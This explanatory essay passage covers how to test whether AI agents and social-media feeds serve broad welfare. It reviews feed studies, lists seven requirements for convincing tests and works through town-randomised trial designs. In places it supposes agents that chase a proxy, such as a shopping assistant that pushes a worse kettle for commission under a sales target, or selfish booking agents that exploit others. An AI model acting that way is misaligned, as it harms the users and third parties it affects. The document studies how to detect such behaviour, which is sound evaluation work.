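Votes are the best of these measures for showing which arrangement people would accept, provided they can try the options first. Prices can reveal a loss that nobody has noticed. Personal reports are the only one that can capture enjoyment, embarrassment or the purchase of a snowboard the buyer has no use for, but people can judge only what they know about.

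A model's own leanings are the weakest basis for deciding what counts as welfare, because they depend so much on the prompt. They are still worth measuring, since they may determine the model's choice whenever nobody has given it a rule.

A researcher can miss things by relying on one measure. For example, suppose four people could all use assistant X, which saves each of them $5 a month, or all use assistant Y, which saves three of them $6 a month and the fourth nothing.

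| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total savings | **$20** | $18 |
| Lowest savings | **$5** | $0 |
| Votes, if people know their own savings | 1 | **3** |
| Satisfaction, if they don't | About the same | About the same |

A company that reported only the vote would choose Y, but if it reported only the savings, it would choose X. If it relied on a satisfaction survey, it might conclude that the choice didn't matter. Anyone who sees all four rows can tell that Y gives three people an extra dollar each and costs the fourth person $5, possibly without that person ever finding out.

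Publishing several measures makes it easier for researchers to advertise whichever one looks best, so they need to name their main measure in advance. They can also report results for each group, as Koster and colleagues did when they charted the rich players' votes separately, because a rule could win 75% of the overall vote even if every rich player voted against it.

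## What evidence would show that a system serves broad welfare and not a narrow objective?

A shopping assistant that recommends a good kettle at a fair price may be built to serve the buyer or to earn the highest commission. If the best kettle also pays the highest commission, both designs would recommend it. To tell them apart, researchers need a case in which a worse kettle pays more.

Commission is a proxy, and a system that pursues a proxy behaves like one that pursues welfare wherever the two agree. If they lead to the same action in 95% of cases, a random sample of ten cases has a 60% chance of containing no disagreement. A good average score on ordinary tasks is therefore weak evidence of the system's objective, and testers have to search for the 5% of cases where the two differ.

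Social media feeds are a useful example because researchers have compared the proxy with what people say they want and have run large trials of alternatives.

### What a feed optimises

Platforms want to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this goal is too general for choosing which post to show a person next, so platforms predict actions they can count. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Engagement often reflects welfare, since people reply to friends and watch videos they enjoy, but they also reply to posts that infuriate them.

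In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where engagement and user satisfaction diverge. In February 2023, they collected two lists for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets from both lists, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

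These are the differences between the algorithm's list and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary):

| | Algorithm compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
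| Wanted to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Averaged over all tweets, engagement ranking gave people slightly more of what they wanted. Only the results for political tweets show a conflict, because there the algorithm chose tweets that people wanted less.

Stated preferences are also only a proxy for welfare. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences, the top ten contained less anger and hostility. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from dropping tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed ranked this way could please its readers but do little for the people under attack. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this problem. The study can't show what a whole platform ranked by stated preferences would look like,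 because it re-ranked so few tweets per person and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the proxy goes wrong. The researchers asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30, where 1 is a perfect match), but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

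One explanation is that people reply to posts they disagree with, and the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but not well tested. Epstein and colleagues' individual-level data cover only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up about 7% of engagement.

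### Does a different feed make people better off?

Ratings of single posts don't establish that a feed harms anyone's life. Two large randomised trials measured well-being more directly, and neither found an effect.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but switching the algorithm on or off didn't significantly change people's life satisfaction.

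*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings of social media feeds on 9,386 people. A browser extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from a range of sources. The researchers measured well-being with the WHO-5, which has five questions, such as how often a person feels cheerful or wakes up rested.

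On average across the five rankings, well-being did not change. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, but people's reported experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, while time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day. X's own ranking therefore probably did not maximise even the time people spent there, at least on desktop computers.

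A smaller trial was more favourable to alternative feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users around the same election. An engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. A third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Enjoyment of a platform is a closer measure of welfare than clicks, but it covers only part of a person's life.

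There is therefore good evidence that engagement ranking shows people political posts they would rather not see, but only weak evidence that changing one person's feed makes that person happier. Stray and colleagues could detect changes of about 0.03 standard deviations in other outcomes. If their well-being measure was at least half as precise, they would almost certainly have noticed an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations. The benefits might be larger if everybody's feed changed, but these trials could not test that.

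### Seven requirements for a convincing test

The feed studies and the agent experiments point to similar requirements. Each one prevents a particular mistake.

- *List everyone the system affects.* Otherwise a transfer can look like a gain, as when sellers fix prices and a benchmark counts only sellers. For a feed, the list includes readers, people who write posts, people whom the posts attack, and people who never use the platform but live under the governments its users elect.

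- *Fix the measures in advance.* With ten independent measures and no real effect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes before the trial, so they could not quietly drop the bad result on user experience and keep the good one on hostility. They also listed their departures from the plan, such as merging two outcomes into one.

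- *Report the worst-off as well as the total.* *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings produced much more consumer surplus than a bestseller list but spread the gains unevenly. Comparing the lowest tenth under each design shows whether the bottom has fallen, but it can't identify who lost, because nobody experiences both designs at once. Researchers therefore also need results for groups they can identify beforehand, such as people on low incomes.

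- *Compare the system with a realistic alternative.* The starting point can determine the result. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on, people's political views became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off for people who already had it did not reverse the effect, probably because they still followed accounts that the algorithm had introduced them to. A trial that only switched the algorithm off could have concluded that it had no political influence. For agents, a prosocial design should have to beat selfish agents under sensible rules, because beating selfish agents under no rules may be easy.

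- *Include partners that exploit the system.* Prosocial agents can do well among themselves and still lose out to selfish ones, as Huang and colleagues warn. A test without selfish partners would miss this.

- *Put the system under pressure to win.* An agent with an easy sales target can meet it honestly, so the test contains no conflict between sales and welfare. The testers should also set a target that the agent can reach only by recommending the worse kettle, and see whether it misses the target.

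- *Follow outcomes over time.* A buyer may be delighted with a kettle that breaks after a month. *Position* (2026), which argues for building language models around users' well-being, recommends asking people again days or weeks later, with established scales of life satisfaction. It also proposes testing whether repeated conversations increase regret or dependence on the assistant. Long studies lose participants, however. Of the 16,823 people who completed Stray and colleagues' first survey, only 3,739 completed the last. Losses were similar in all the groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely.

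### When one person's agent affects another person

Most randomised trials assign each person to a version of a product by chance and compare the groups. This works for a headache pill because one person's pill doesn't affect another's headache. When agents interact, this method can give the wrong answer even with perfect randomisation and millions of participants.

Suppose a company gives half of its users an agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the other half an agent that always defects, and the agents meet at random. Cooperators average 1 point and defectors average 2. Because the cooperative agent scores 1 point less for its user, the company drops it and gives everyone the one that defects. Each user now gets 1 point, but would have got 2 if everyone had been given the cooperative agent.

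| | Cooperative agent | Selfish agent | Apparent effect of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the users have each agent | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Everyone in a market has the same agent | 2 | 1 | +1 |

Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. In a market with both cooperative and selfish agents, people using selfish agents benefit from other people's cooperative ones, so the comparison group no longer shows what outcomes would be without cooperative agents.

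Interference can also make a useless product look valuable. Anthropic reported that in Project Deal, sellers represented by the stronger model received $24.18 on average when the buyer had the weaker model and $18.63 when the buyer also had the stronger one. These averages may cover different goods, so the gap is not a reliable estimate of how much the stronger model saved buyers. But if a better agent mainly gains money at the other side's expense, a trial with individual users will show an advantage that disappears once everybody has one.

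The feed trials have the same limitation. Stray and colleagues point out that their design cannot measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed. People who see less hostile content may share less of it, and politicians and journalists may write differently if outrage no longer brings them an audience. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to increase the benefit, which is reasonable but untested.

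### A trial that randomises whole markets

One way to get this evidence is to give everyone in a market the same design, then compare markets that use different designs. Suppose agents book plumbers for residents and manage the plumbers' calendars. A selfish agent reserves several plumbers and cancels all but one. A cooperative agent reserves one, gives way to more urgent jobs and passes free slots to other agents.

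The researchers choose towns far enough apart that few plumbers work in more than one, and assign each town by chance to one of three versions:

- All the agents are selfish.
- All the agents are cooperative.
- The agents are cooperative except for those of a tenth of the users, whose agents exploit the others.

Every town charges for late cancellations, since a platform could easily introduce that rule without changing its agents. The third version could give real people a worse deal, so the researchers would need their consent and a way to compensate them.

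Randomising towns requires more people, because residents of the same town resemble each other. They share the same plumbers, prices and burst pipes in a cold winter. If there are *m* people per town, and the correlation between the outcomes of two people in the same town is *r*, the required number of people rises by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*.

With 50 people per town and a within-town correlation of 0.05, a trial that randomises towns needs 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as many people as one that randomises individuals. The 50 people in a town provide as much information as about 14 unrelated people.

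To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations between two versions, an individually randomised trial needs 393 people per version. Multiplying by 3.45 gives 1,356 people per version, or 28 towns of 50 users each. Testing three versions therefore requires 84 towns and 4,200 users.

Adding towns helps much more than adding people to each town. With 100 users per town, the design effect rises to 5.95, and each version still needs 24 towns. Even with unlimited users per town, each version would need about 20. Comparing one large city with another would provide almost no evidence, even with millions of users, because any other difference between the cities could explain the result.

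The researchers also need to measure what happens to people without an agent. Here are possible outcomes for three groups, with the results that would count against the cooperative design:

| Group | What to measure over a year | What would count against cooperative agents |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Consumer surplus; whether the repairs lasted | The lowest tenth fall behind, or the gain disappears when some agents exploit the others |
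| Plumbers | Income per hour, including time lost to cancellations | Income falls, or rises only because the agents keep prices high |
| Residents who book by phone | Price and waiting time | They pay more or wait longer than in towns with selfish agents |

The last group, residents who book by phone, is the easiest to neglect. If the researchers surveyed 50 users per town but only ten phone bookers, and the correlation was the same, they could reliably detect only changes of about 0.29 standard deviations or more among the phone bookers. They could easily miss a smaller harm.

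A trial that finds no statistically significant harm has not necessarily shown that a design is harmless. Suppose phone customers wait 0.1 days longer in towns with the cooperative design, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 days shorter to 0.8 days longer. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a delay of 0.8 days. If the researchers had decided beforehand to accept an added delay of at most half a day, this trial would not have shown that the cooperative design was safe for phone customers.

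### Is broad welfare too contested or too slow to measure?

A developer could object that no company can run such trials for every product. People disagree about how to weigh a plumber's income against a customer's waiting time, and a new model may replace the one under test before the year ends. The plumbing study would also need around 1,200 towns per version to detect a change of 0.03 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in Stray and colleagues' trial.

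This is a strong argument against demanding proof that a system benefits everybody, but a much weaker one against testing for harm, because harm to a named group is easier to show. A claim of general benefit covers every group, every important outcome and some way of adding them up, but a critic can challenge it with one group, one outcome and a fair comparison. People who disagree about how much a plumber's income matters can still agree that phone customers are waiting two days longer.

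Large harms also take less data to find. By the same formula, detecting a harm of half a standard deviation would take only about five towns per version, although a few more would be wise because the formula underestimates how many are needed when the number is this small. Researchers could run a short trial of this kind for each major new model and save the long one for designs that pass. They could also use the long trials to learn which early signs, such as complaints after a week, predict what people report after a year.

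The critic has to name the group and the outcome beforehand, for the same reason as the developer. The developer shouldn't be the only one to choose the groups, because it could leave out those most likely to be harmed.

Evidence of harm doesn't always mean that a system should be withdrawn. Ending a cartel harms its members, and a better booking agent may take work from plumbers who do bad repairs. Whether such losses are acceptable is a question of values that a trial can't answer, but a trial can show who loses and how much, so that people can at least debate the system's real effects. If the trial shows gains for users and no unacceptable loss for plumbers or phone customers, the developer can claim that the system did better than a particular alternative, for those groups and over that year. That claim is narrower than "serves broad welfare", but other people can check it.
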